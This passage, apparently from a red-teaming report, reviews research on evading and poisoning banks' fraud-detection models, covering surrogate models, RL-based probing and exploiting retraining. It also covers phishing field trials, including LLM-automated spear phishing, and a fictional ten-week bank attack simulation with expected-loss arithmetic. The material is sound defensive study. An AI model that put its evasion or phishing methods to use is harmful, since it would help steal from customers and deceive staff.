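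Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out two more differences. A doctored picture usually has to look normal to people, but investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a payment can look strange as long as the model passes it. This helps the attacker. But every query is a real attempt at fraud, and if it fails, the attacker may also lose the card. A gang with a limited supply of stolen cards therefore has to start making money while it is still learning what works.

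Zeng and colleagues measured how much such restrictions matter. They attacked a neural network trained on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of online payments, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. With no restrictions, the attack ruined the network's ability to rank frauds above honest payments, but none of the altered records was valid. Some described impossibilities, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In a test set of roughly 11,800 payments, an attack that repaired each record as it went along produced an average of 94 valid records that changed the network's classification. That number fell to about 4 when the attack was also limited to fields that a fraudster might control.

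The same kind of attack was more dangerous on a collection of loan applications. An attack that kept the records valid throughout and changed only what a borrower could change succeeded more than 2,800 times, compared with about 4 times for one that discarded invalid records at the end. Borrowers report their own income and choose the size and purpose of the loan, and the model relied on features like these. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model uses. A red team could check this overlap before designing an attack.

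The payment result is encouraging for banks, but the benchmark counts any changed verdict, not just fraud that gets through. It limits the size of changes to a record without considering what they would cost a criminal. It also treats each record separately, whereas a real gang can send several payments, and each one that passes changes the history the bank uses to judge the next.

### Getting payments through

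In early experiments, the attacker imitated the victim. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguised frauds this way and tested it with data from one of Italy's largest banks. The 2020 study, by a team with several of the same members, also let the attacker practise beforehand.

The imagined gang has infected a customer's device or phished their login, so it can see a month of past payments and send money in the customer's name. It also has an old set of bank records, which it uses to train a surrogate model. For each victim, the gang chooses an amount and looks for a time when the payment would fit the victim's recent activity. It calculates the aggregated features, runs the payment through the surrogate, and sends it only if the surrogate classifies it as legitimate.

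Carminati and colleagues tested this on payments that about 58,000 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. The black-box attacker trained its surrogate on the same bank's records from 2012 and 2013. The records contained no known frauds, so the team generated some with the help of banking experts. The six target detectors included Banksealer, which the bank was using. The attacker tried three plans, each with 1,600 intended frauds: twenty payments of €2,500 per victim, ten of €10,000, or five of €15,000.

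With the third plan, the random forest missed 62 per cent of the black-box gang's payments, Banksealer missed 75 per cent and logistic regression missed 98 per cent. The gang took about €8.1 million, €11.7 million and €16.2 million respectively from 320 simulated victims.

These percentages make the attack look safer for the gang than it was, because a whole series of payments had to pass. If ten payments each had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, all ten would pass only 35 per cent of the time. In the first plan, where the gang sent more payments, the random forest caught at least one fraud against 93 per cent of the victims, compared with 68 per cent in the third. Logistic regression detected none of the attacks in the first plan. Small payments were less profitable. The gang got 16 per cent of the money it had aimed for with the first plan and 34 per cent with the third.

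Even this "black-box" gang has a good deal of help, since it can watch its victims and it owns a bank's old records. Lunghi and colleagues take both away. Their attacker has a supply of cards and learns only from whether each payment passes. They divide the features of a payment into three groups:

*x* = (*x*<sub>c</sub>, *x*<sub>k</sub>, *x*<sub>u</sub>)

The attacker controls *x*<sub>c</sub> (such as the amount), knows but can't change *x*<sub>k</sub> (such as card details), and doesn't know *x*<sub>u</sub> (such as the card's payment history). The detector returns *f*(*x*) = 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it lets it through. The attacker's reward for each attempt is 1 − *f*(*x*), and the attacker tries to collect as much reward as possible in a limited number of attempts.

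FRAUD-RLA does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. It reads *x*<sub>k</sub>, draws values for *x*<sub>c</sub> from a probability distribution, submits the payment, and adjusts the distribution to make values like the successful ones more likely. It also learns which values go together, because a large amount may look normal in a jeweller's shop but odd in a bakery.

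The results depended heavily on the detector. On artificial card payments, with the histories of both the card and the shop's terminal hidden from the attacker, the program got 80 per cent of its first 300 payments past a neural network and averaged 97 per cent over 4,000. Against a random forest, it succeeded with 24 per cent of the first 300 and 28 per cent over 4,000, hardly better than a simple method that copied the statistics of honest payments. The random forest did worse on real card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, the program succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts over 300 payments and 64 per cent over 4,000. But the publisher of those data had disguised the features to protect customers, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled.

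These figures are hard to translate into a criminal's earnings. The program gets the same reward for a payment of €1 as for one of €1,000, so its training does not favour more profitable fraud. A success rate of 24 per cent over 300 attempts also means 228 blocked payments, and a gang might lose a card each time. The data contained equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, unlike a real bank's, and the detector stayed the same throughout the attack. The experiment does show that an attacker can learn to evade some models without a copy of the model or its training data.

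### Turning retraining against the bank

Paladini and colleagues studied what happens when the gang attacks for two months while the bank keeps retraining its model. The gang again watches its victims and tests payments on a surrogate. It starts with amounts that suit each victim's habits and lowers any amount the surrogate rejects. Once some payments have passed, the gang waits for the bank to retrain and then tries larger ones. If the bank detects a fraud, it protects that customer's account from further theft.

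The gang poisons the training data without breaking into it. The bank itself adds the fraudulent payments, labelled "honest", because its model has passed them. These payments also become part of the victim's payment history, so the gang's account is no longer a new recipient and a higher amount is closer to the victim's average.

The team simulated attacks on 30 customers at a time against six detectors. On average, the black-box gang stole between about €42,000 and €350,000, and the detectors caught at least one fraud against 54 to 91 per cent of the victims. The surrogate rejected about nine out of ten of the payments that the gang considered, and between 49 and 83 per cent of those the gang sent got past the detectors. The gang usually did best when it raised the amounts quickly, even though this made the attack easier to notice.

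The gang's weekly takings grew in all of these settings, and in three they more than doubled each week on average. Some of that growth comes from the gang's plan to ask for more each time, so it doesn't prove that the model had become much weaker. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made little difference. The published comparisons don't include a bank that never retrains, so it is unclear how much the gang gained from changing the model and how much from repeating an evasion that worked.

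In a test on a live bank, the first few payments matter most. Once a red team has shown that they pass, it can run the later stages on a copy of the system.

### What inside knowledge is worth

The two Italian experiments let us directly compare attackers with different knowledge. The grey-box gang knows which features the detector uses, and in the poisoning experiment it also knows when the bank retrains. The white-box gang knows everything and can use an exact copy of the detector as its surrogate. The table gives the money stolen and, in brackets, the share of victims for whom the bank detected the attack. The evasion figures are for five payments of €15,000 per victim, and the poisoning figures are for the gang that raised its amounts fastest. The support vector machine in the last row separates honest from fraudulent payments with a single boundary.

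| Attack and detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, random forest | €8.1m (68%) | €8.3m (66%) | €7.7m (0%) |
| Evasion, logistic regression | €16.2m (5%) | €16.4m (0%) | €23.2m (0%) |
| Poisoning, random forest | €65,000 (91%) | €105,000 (87%) | €347,000 (0%) |
| Poisoning, support vector machine | €350,000 (57%) | €305,000 (58%) | €1,029,000 (0%) |

Partial knowledge helped surprisingly little, probably because the black-box gang was already well equipped. Anyone who has studied fraud detection can guess that a bank looks at recent totals and new recipients, and the gang's surrogate model was trained on data from the same bank's customers. In the last row, the grey-box gang even stole less than the black-box gang, though the choice of victims may account for some of the difference. Carminati and colleagues also gave one gang the detector's training data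 but no knowledge of its features, and this brought no clear advantage either.

The white-box gang, which had full knowledge of the detector, ran no risk of detection because it could discard every payment that the detector would have flagged. It did not always make more money, however. Against the random forest in the first row, it held back about two-thirds of its planned payments and made slightly less than the others, though a criminal who fears arrest might still prefer that result.

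Attacks may be harder to transfer between models when the attacker's data come from outside the target bank. Both Italian teams acknowledge that they used only one bank's records. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes a case even more favourable to the attacker, who alters fraudulent transactions to fool a logistic regression model and then tries them on a random forest trained on the same data. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but criminals would seldom have the bank's training data.

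A real gang probably resembles a black-box attacker with fewer resources than the Italian experiments assume. Carminati and colleagues say that bank records are very difficult to obtain. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. A gang that has put malware on customers' devices can see payment histories, but it may still lack the data to train a good surrogate model. The white-box attacker is closer to a corrupt employee or someone who has stolen the model, and Carminati and colleagues include this attacker mainly to find the worst possible loss.

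Fraudsters seem to react when a payment fails. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) study real sequences of fraudulent payments from Ant International, a large payment company. They record the card and device used, the amount, the time since the last attempt and the outcome. Their program looks for a scoring rule that would explain the fraudsters' choices. For example, the rule can give a weight to changing the card but keeping the same device after the company rejects a payment as too risky.

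This experiment is closer to an emulation than the others, since it starts from what fraudsters did. The fraudsters may not have been running learning programs of their own, however. The method assumes that their choices follow some preference, and a person with stolen cards could produce the same pattern by trying one after another. For the bank example, a red team could still reasonably begin with an attacker who knows only whether payments pass and changes cards, amounts and timing in response. It could later add a surrogate model or a list of features as a leg-up, and record how much that changed the result.

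### Defences and their cost in false alarms

Even without special defences, the bank's choice of model makes a large difference to how well it resists attack. Random forests were harder to evade than neural networks in both Italian experiments and in most of Lunghi and colleagues' tests. Ordinary test scores don't reliably show which model will resist better. On the artificial card payments, both models caught almost the same share of normal frauds, but the neural network let through far more of the attacker's payments. In the poisoning experiment, XGBoost had the best ordinary scores but lost about four times as much as the random forest to the fast-moving black-box gang.

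Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the detector on imitation attacks. The bank takes genuine payments and keeps their amounts and times, which a careful attacker would try to make look normal. It changes details that the attacker would find harder to imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection. If the current model passes an altered payment, the bank labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data.

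The defence reduced the average amount stolen by black-box gangs by 99 per cent for XGBoost, 93 per cent for the random forest and 57 per cent for the neural network. XGBoost stopped the grey-box gangs completely. The defence worked mainly by catching the first frauds, before the gang could build on them. It was less effective against a gang that had already got through, and for one model, which combined a random forest with a detector of unusual payments, it helped little and sometimes increased losses. White-box gangs still escaped detection, but they stole between 24 and 76 per cent less on average.

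The defence increased false alarms by between 13 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. In the earlier example, a bank holding 2,100 honest payments a month would instead hold between about 2,400 and 3,800. Someone has to review those payments, and some customers will need the money to arrive that day. The bank could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more ordinary fraud. Whether the defence is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many sophisticated attacks the bank expects, which it can't learn from these experiments.

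Two established defences did no better than leaving the detector unchanged. One looked for unusual records in the training data, but the gang had designed its payments to resemble the victims' normal ones. The other was the standard form of adversarial training, which adds small, calculated changes to training examples and teaches the model to classify them correctly. When a neural network was trained this way, losses to the black-box gang rose by 13 per cent.

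Zeng and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments. Under their realistic attack, adversarial training raised it from 0.41 to 0.45 on the online payments and from 0.11 to 0.32 on the loan data. The two papers' results don't really conflict, because Zeng and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of attack they used to test it. Paladini and colleagues trained theirs with image-style changes, then tested it against a gang that behaved differently. A bank that orders a test of this defence should therefore ask the red team to use at least one method the model's developers haven't seen.

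Zeng and colleagues also tried limiting extreme values before passing the data to the model, which lowered the score on the online payments to 0.37. They don't report how many more honest payments either defence would block at a fixed threshold.

Little public evidence is available from commercial tests of fraud models. A HiddenLayer case study (2024) describes work for an unnamed financial company with more than 50 million users. HiddenLayer's testers looked for the features that an attacker could most usefully influence, and tried to change verdicts from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" by altering as few features as possible. HiddenLayer says the client received a ranked list of weaknesses. It also recommends monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack, and sells a product for this. The case study gives no success rates, losses or false-alarm figures.

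## Field trials of phishing against employees

The gang in the bank example can also reach the money through an employee. A phishing message might get the gang a login, an active session, an approved payment or just useful information, and the bank needs different defences for each.

Attackers can steal a bank employee's login by copying the bank's sign-in page and waiting for the employee to type in a password. One-time codes add limited protection because the fake page can pass both the password and the code to the real site. The real site then sends back a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. The attackers can use the cookie to act as the employee until the session ends.

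Attackers may not need a login if they can deceive an employee who can approve payments. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank manager who approved a $35 million transfer in 2021 after fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice of an executive the manager had spoken to before. Stronger sign-in would not have prevented the transfer, but calling the executive back on a known number might have.

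The gang could also simply ask an employee which payments the bank holds for review.

Clicking a phishing link gives an attacker little unless the page exploits a flaw in the browser. Otherwise, the attacker usually has to get the employee to do something more, and then get past the sign-in checks and into an account with useful permissions before the organization's defenders notice.

### What a phishing rate counts

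Organisations test their staff by sending simulated phishing messages and recording what people do. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a trial with a large company, which sent each of 14,733 employees eight messages over 15 months. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17 campaigns at a research university. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) covers 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, who received one message each. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a smaller test.

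| Trial | Opened | Clicked | Entered data or took a similar risk | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | — | 5.7% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Hydari and colleagues | 35.2% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Rozema and Davis | — | 10.4% | — | 9.6% |
| *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* | At least 6% | 26% | 17% | 11% |

None of these columns shows how many employees gave the testers usable access.

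The open rate is the least reliable measure. Testers count a message as opened when the mail program loads a tiny hidden image, which many programs block. This is why 26 per cent of people in the smaller test clicked on a message but only 6 per cent were recorded as opening it.

Click counts can be too high because security software sometimes follows links to check them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's systems.

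Not everyone who clicks enters a password. In the smaller test, about two-thirds as many people entered data as clicked. Mirashi describes a simulation at Credins Bank in Albania in which 37 per cent of employees clicked but only 14 per cent submitted sensitive information. Some people who enter data may type nonsense. Lain and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened because the company did not check the passwords.

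Even a correct password may be useless if the bank uses passkeys or hardware security keys. With these, the employee's device proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge from the website. The browser ties the signature to that site's web address, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one. If the bank accepts no other kind of sign-in, a fake login page could collect hundreds of passwords without giving the gang a single working login. The gang would need another method, such as infecting a computer or persuading the helpdesk to register a new device. Click rates therefore overstate access most at banks that have strong sign-in and no weaker route open.

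The rates also apply only to messages that are delivered. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the organisation set its filters to let the tests through. By contrast, TechRadar's *Thousands of employees could be falling victim to obvious phishing scams* reports an estimate by the security company Netskope that three in 1,000 bank employees click on a real phishing link each month. That figure counts employees per month, not clicks per delivered message, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests how much filters can reduce clicks.

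### The message matters more than the training

Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The health system randomly divided them into five groups. Employees who clicked saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

The share of employees who clicked ranged from 1.8 per cent for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Employees completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions and often closed the page at once. Those who finished an interactive session were less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

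Lain and colleagues found that employees sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake went on to make more mistakes than those who saw no page. Some said in a questionnaire that the page had made them feel safe. Rozema and Davis tested mandatory training completed beforehand and found no significant overall effect. However, their untrained group had only 462 people, and some of their figures suggest that training may help against the most convincing messages.

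Warnings worked much better. When the mail program showed a warning above the simulated messages, employees in the trial by Lain and colleagues clicked about two-thirds less often. But the company put these warnings only on its own tests, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

A bank's click rate means little unless the bank also says how convincing the message was. Rozema and Davis found that clicks rose from 7 per cent for messages that were easy to recognise as phishing to 15 per cent for hard ones, and they point out that a company can meet a target of about 2 per cent by sending easy ones. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which compares simulations at 36 organisations, found large differences between industries, so a hospital's click rate may not apply to a bank.

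Even a low click rate per message adds up for an attacker who keeps trying. At UC San Diego Health, about 10 per cent of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month, but 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth.

### Messages written by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could write phishing messages as well as people could. They sent messages to 101 volunteers, most of them recruited around universities. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary spam, 54 per cent for messages by human experts, 54 per cent for messages that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56 per cent when a person could correct the AI's work. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click moved the result by about four percentage points. The volunteers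 had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which made them easier to reach than a bank's staff.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers' program searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found about the person, and wrote a message based on that summary. It ran freely available models on the researchers' own computers.

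These personalised messages drew clicks from 10.4 per cent of the employees who received them, compared with about 4 per cent for generic messages. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees got 24 per cent to click, but would have needed nearly 390 hours to write to everyone the program targeted. The program's messages cost about three cents each.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the generic messages went to people about whom the program had found nothing online, and these people seem to have clicked less in general. Among people with some public information, generic messages had click rates of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, depending on the group, so personalisation nearly doubled the rate. It hardly helped against the people with the most public information. On the other hand, the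 researchers chose modest models and did not try to find the best ones, so a gang with a current leading model could probably do better.

The evidence on voice phishing is thinner. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people listened to scam scripts and judged whether the voice was human. It didn't test whether employees would obey a synthetic voice, and an employee may well obey one that sounds slightly odd if it seems to be the boss's. Mirashi included phone calls in the test at Credins Bank, but the 37 and 14 per cent figures don't separate them from email.

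### How one report can end a campaign

A phishing campaign usually sends similar messages to many people. If one recipient reports the message, the security team can delete the other copies, block the fake site, and end the sessions of anyone who has already signed in there. A bank where 10 per cent of staff click but someone reports the message may therefore be safer than one where 5 per cent click and nobody reports it.

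Employee reporting works only if the reports arrive quickly. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes of the message and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign targeted 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. The reports took little work to handle because software sorted them first, leaving the company's specialists with about 1.5 a day.

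Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 of their messages. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. Chance alone would produce roughly this result when clicks and reports are about equally common, so a bank can't count on a report arriving before the first click. Half an hour is also short if a person has to read the report before the bank responds.

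Trials may miss some of the help that colleagues could give each other in a real attack, such as calling out a warning to the office. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long test that split employees into 30 groups, partly to stop them from warning one another.

Early reports from employees offer less protection against a gang that writes to three carefully chosen people. Fewer people can report the messages, and individually written messages are harder to find in other mailboxes. A reused web address may still expose the gang, and Czybik and colleagues assume that a cost-conscious attacker would reuse one.

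### A live message or an assumed login

The trials leave little doubt that someone at a large bank will eventually click a phishing link. A red team that spends weeks proving this again has less time to attack the payment system. It can instead start from an assumed compromise, in which the control team gives it an employee's login or control of a work laptop. In the European bank test this would count as a leg-up, but in other tests the two sides often plan it from the beginning.

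A live phishing exercise tests the email filter, the sign-in system, employees' willingness to report and the defenders' response. It is a poor way to measure how easily staff fall for phishing, because a red team that wants to stay hidden writes to only a few people. If ten employees each had a 10 per cent chance of clicking, all ten would ignore the message about a third of the time, so a test with no clicks would be weak evidence that staff can resist phishing.

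When testers are given a login instead of phishing for one, they test only the later defences. Much of the result depends on which login they get, since a fraud investigator's account may lead straight to the held payments while a branch employee's may not. The login should also be one that phishing could plausibly produce. If a bank uses passkeys and the control team hands over a session that is already logged in, the testers have skipped the defence most likely to stop them, and their report should explain how a real gang could have got past it.

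A red team can combine the two by sending live messages first and keeping a login in reserve. Alternatively, an insider who knows about the test can click on purpose from an ordinary work computer. This tests the technical defences without deceiving the person who clicks, but it doesn't show whether other employees would have clicked or raised the alarm.

### Limits on deceiving staff

A phishing test deceives people who have not agreed to that particular deception, and asking them first would spoil the test. The employees whom Lain and colleagues studied knew that their company sometimes ran phishing exercises, but nobody told them about the study or explained it afterwards. At the German university, the administration and the staff council insisted that Czybik and colleagues warn employees that a test was coming and explain it at the end. The warning may have made people more careful than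 usual.

Testers also rule out some messages. Rozema and Davis excluded distressing stories, such as a family emergency. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues cancelled a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name because it caused too much confusion. Criminals don't observe these limits, so the tests may understate how many people a cruel message would fool. But a red team can still learn a great deal from messages that frighten no one. At UC San Diego Health, a dull message about holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent of its recipients.

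How an employer treats the people who click matters at least as much. UC San Diego Health promised its employees that the results would not affect their jobs, and the company in the 15-month study did not keep the passwords employees typed. A red team has to be even more careful, because it may deceive only two or three people, and their colleagues can easily guess who they were. If their employer punishes them, the next employee who clicks has a reason not to report it.

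## A worked simulation against a bank's fraud model and staff

The bank and the gang in this simulation are fictional, nobody has run the test, and the success rates are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The design draws on real bank robberies and on a framework for describing fraud that MITRE published in April 2026.

### The gang and its ten weeks

The gang has four members, €12,000 and ten weeks. It wants to move money out of customers' accounts before the bank can block it. Its members can set up a fake login page and use stolen passwords, but they can't find software flaws unknown to the manufacturer or afford to buy them. They start with stolen logins for ten customers' accounts. They know no more about the fraud-detection model than any customer could, which makes them black-box attackers. The logins and the outside accounts that will receive the money cost €8,000,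 which leaves €4,000 for phishing the bank's employees.

Such a gang doesn't need much skill, because it can buy most of what it needs. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarises research by the security company Rapid7 on the small shops and Telegram channels that replaced several large criminal markets. These shops and channels sell instruction manuals, stolen logins, access to other people's mail servers, and phone numbers that a fraudster can use to pose as a company's IT helpdesk.

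Criminals have robbed banks without using unknown software flaws, so a simulation that rules them out can still be realistic. In 2015 Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, described a campaign in which a gang called Carbanak phished bank employees, used no unknown flaws, and took between $2.5 million and about $10 million from each bank it robbed.

The ten-week limit is harder on the gang. A Carbanak robbery took two to four months from the first infected computer to the cash, and the European test has a twelve-week minimum. The control team therefore prepares a leg-up, a working employee login that the testers receive if they don't have one by the end of week 4.

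A real gang might bribe an employee. In a 2026 case, the US Justice Department said that a bank employee had received at least $155,000 in bribes and facilitated about $3.4 million in fraud losses, or roughly $22 for every dollar of bribes. Testers can't offer bribes, so the simulation doesn't test whether this bank's employees would accept one.

### Test accounts, flags and limits

Months before the attack, the control team opens ten accounts for fictional customers and gives each an ordinary history of salary, rent and shopping. Without that history, the test would mostly show how the bank treats new customers. Someone in compliance has to know about the accounts, since a bank can't normally open one for a person who doesn't exist.

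The accounts hold the bank's own money. A limit outside the fraud-detection model allows each account only one payment of €5,000 to the testers' recipients, which caps the total at €50,000 even if a tester makes a mistake. The money goes to ten accounts at a second bank that has agreed to take part. If a fraud analyst rings one of the customers about a payment, a member of the control team answers as the customer and denies authorising it.

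The testers have four flags:

1. **Access:** they sign in as an employee of the payments office who can read the bank's fraud procedures but can't release payments.
2. **Knowledge:** they copy a marked page from the guide to handling fraud alerts.
3. **Payment:** a €5,000 payment reaches an outside account without anyone at the bank having reviewed it.
4. **Cash:** they move that money to a further account before the bank asks for it back.

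Because the employee can only read the procedures, the test can measure whether inside knowledge helps the gang get payments past the model.

The testers must stop at once if they reach a real customer's data or money, if their payments delay anyone else's, or if the bank is dealing with a real attack. The control team can also stop the test if a manager tries to discipline an employee who fell for the phishing. The team keeps a separate list of all test payments so that the bank can exclude them from the model's training data.

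### Seven tactics, from research to cash

The Fight Fraud Framework, or F3, is a catalogue of what fraudsters do. MITRE built it with the same structure as ATT&CK, with help from Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, Standard Chartered and others. The first version focuses on fraud as banks see it.

MITRE adapted five of F3's seven tactics from ATT&CK and added two, Positioning and Monetization. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that ATT&CK did not cover how criminals prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value.

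Positioning is what a fraudster does after gaining access and before sending the money. It includes collecting information, changing account settings and preparing the transaction. FedPayments Improvement's *Account Takeover Fraud Lifecycle* gives typical examples from stolen customer accounts, such as checking the balance, studying the customer's spending and finding the transaction limits.

Monetization means turning stolen assets into money the fraudster can use. Sending the fraudulent payment belongs to a different tactic, Execution. The distinction matters because a payment that has left the bank may still be in the recipient's account, where the two banks can freeze it. The gang succeeds only when it has moved the money out of the banks' reach.

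ATT&CK covers theft only in outline. MITRE ATT&CK's *Financial Theft* (2023) is a single technique with no sub-techniques, and it includes ransom demands, stolen cryptocurrency and fraudulent invoices. It belongs to the tactic Impact, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE group behind F3, describes as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. One example is a gang that watched its victims' systems for months to learn how legitimate transactions worked before attempting fraudulent ones. F3 would class the watching as Positioning and the transactions as Execution. A red team that planned from ATT&CK alone could describe the phishing in detail but would have only one label for all the steps of the theft, from choosing the first payment to emptying the last account.

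F3 has its own gap in covering AI. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes only techniques whose effects a bank can see during the fraud. This excludes offline work such as training a surrogate model, which ATLAS covers better. The gang in this example has no bank records to train a surrogate on, so F3 is enough.

F3 appeared on 9 April 2026 with a tactic called Defense Evasion. On 28 April, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic of that name into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A bank that uses the current ATT&CK with the April version of F3 has to match the old tactic to the two new ones by hand.

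The tactics do not follow a fixed sequence, and a fraud need not include all of them. F3's forerunner, a framework from the financial industry's information-sharing body FS-ISAC, instead divides fraud into five successive phases. Teams using that framework list the techniques, warning signs and controls for each phase, and the table below does something similar for the simulation. The warning signs in the table were constructed for this example, as MITRE's April publications did not provide any. Trifiletti writes in *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* that the next part of the work is planned for autumn 2026.

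| Tactic | The gang's aim | What the bank might notice | Evidence the testers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (weeks 1–2) | Find out who works in payments and what limits the bank publishes | Probably nothing | Each fact found, with its source |
| Resource Development (weeks 1–2) | Prepare a fake site, a mail server and outside accounts | A new web address that resembles the bank's | Costs, and the date each item was ready |
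| Initial Access (week 3) | Get an employee's login | Employees' reports; a sign-in from an unknown device | Times of delivery, first report and first sign-in |
| Positioning (weeks 3–7) | Read the fraud procedures; study the ten customers' habits | An employee opening files they seldom use | Pages read, and how each changed the plan |
| Execution (week 8) | Send ten payments of €5,000 | High scores; several customers paying new recipients | Time, score and outcome of each payment |
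| Defense Evasion (throughout) | Make sign-ins and payments look normal | Small mismatches in device, place or timing | Alerts raised, and why staff closed them |
| Monetization (weeks 8–10) | Move the money beyond recall | Money leaving the recipient's account at once | Time from release to onward transfer; money recovered |

The bank has little chance of detecting the gang's activity in the first two weeks. Its best chance comes between weeks 3 and 8, after the gang has read the procedures but before it has sent any money.

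### What the employee's login gives away

With the customers' logins, the gang can see balances and past payments, but it can only guess which new payments the bank will hold. The employee's files may show which details of a payment tend to raise its score, which payments always go to a person, and how quickly staff deal with alerts. The gang still doesn't have the model, but this partial knowledge makes it a grey-box attacker, able to drop the payments most likely to fail before it sends any.

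Criminals have used inside access in a similar way. According to Securelist, the Carbanak gang did not necessarily know how a bank worked before breaking in. It recorded video of employees' screens and logged what they typed. The video quality was poor but good enough for the gang to learn the bank's routines. The gang then took money out through cash machines or SWIFT, the network banks use for international transfers.

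Sygnia's *Elephant Beetle* describes an even closer parallel, a gang also known as FIN13 that robbed financial and commercial companies in Latin America. The gang spent up to a month establishing itself in a victim's network and several more months studying how the company processed payments. It then stole millions of dollars through small transactions that resembled legitimate ones. If the company blocked a theft, the gang lay low for a few months and then returned to attack a different system.

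These cases show that criminals study payment procedures from the inside and shape their thefts to match. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no machine-learning model appears among the obstacles in either account. Attackers in the Italian experiments stole little more when they had partial knowledge, but they already had old records from the same bank, and this gang has none. The gang also learns how people handle alerts, which the experiments did not include. It might therefore gain more from inside knowledge, but nobody has measured how much.

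### What the phishing is worth

The gang phishes 30 employees. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of giving it a working login. That is probably a little high, judging by the larger field trials described earlier. Each employee has a 95 per cent chance of not giving the gang a login, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.79

An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 against one person therefore succeeds nearly four times out of five against 30 people.

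Suppose the bank notices half of the successful campaigns and cuts off access before the gang learns anything. The chance that the gang gets in and stays unnoticed is then half of 0.79, or about 0.39.

The gang then sends ten payments of €5,000. Without inside knowledge, each has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so on average two pass and the bank loses €10,000. With inside knowledge, the chance rises to 60 per cent and the average loss to €30,000. If *q* is the chance of unnoticed access, the expected loss is:

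(1 − *q*) × €10,000 + *q* × €30,000 = €10,000 + €20,000 × *q*

With *q* at about 0.39, the expected loss is about €17,850. Phishing added €7,850 of that, even though the employee could not release any payments.

The €17,850 figure is an average over many hypothetical attacks. In a single attack, the bank would usually lose closer to €10,000 if the phishing failed and €30,000 if it succeeded. The calculation also assumes the bank loses all the money from every payment that gets through, although it may recover some.

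Most of the uncertainty lies in the pass rate's jump from 20 to 60 per cent. If inside knowledge raised it only to 25 per cent, phishing would add about €1,000, and the gang would have wasted most of the €4,000 it spent. The bank should ask the red team to measure this effect directly before using the result to justify a large purchase.

If the phishing fails, the control team can give the testers a login as a leg-up, so they can still measure how much it helps their payments. The bank can then multiply this result by a separate estimate of how often a gang would get in. It must not count the leg-up as a phishing success, because that would set the chance of unnoticed access to 1 and raise the expected loss to €30,000.

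### Better sign-in or a better model

The bank could give all its employees phishing-resistant sign-in, such as the passkeys described earlier. Suppose this reduces the chance of access to zero. Alternatively, the bank could improve the fraud-detection model so that half as many of the gang's payments pass, whether or not the gang has inside knowledge.

| Bank's choice | Chance of unnoticed access | Pass rate without / with inside knowledge | Expected loss |
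|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.39 | 20% / 60% | €17,850 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | 0 | 20% / not applicable | €10,000 |
| Better model | 0.39 | 10% / 30% | €8,900 |
| Both | 0 | 10% / not applicable | €5,000 |

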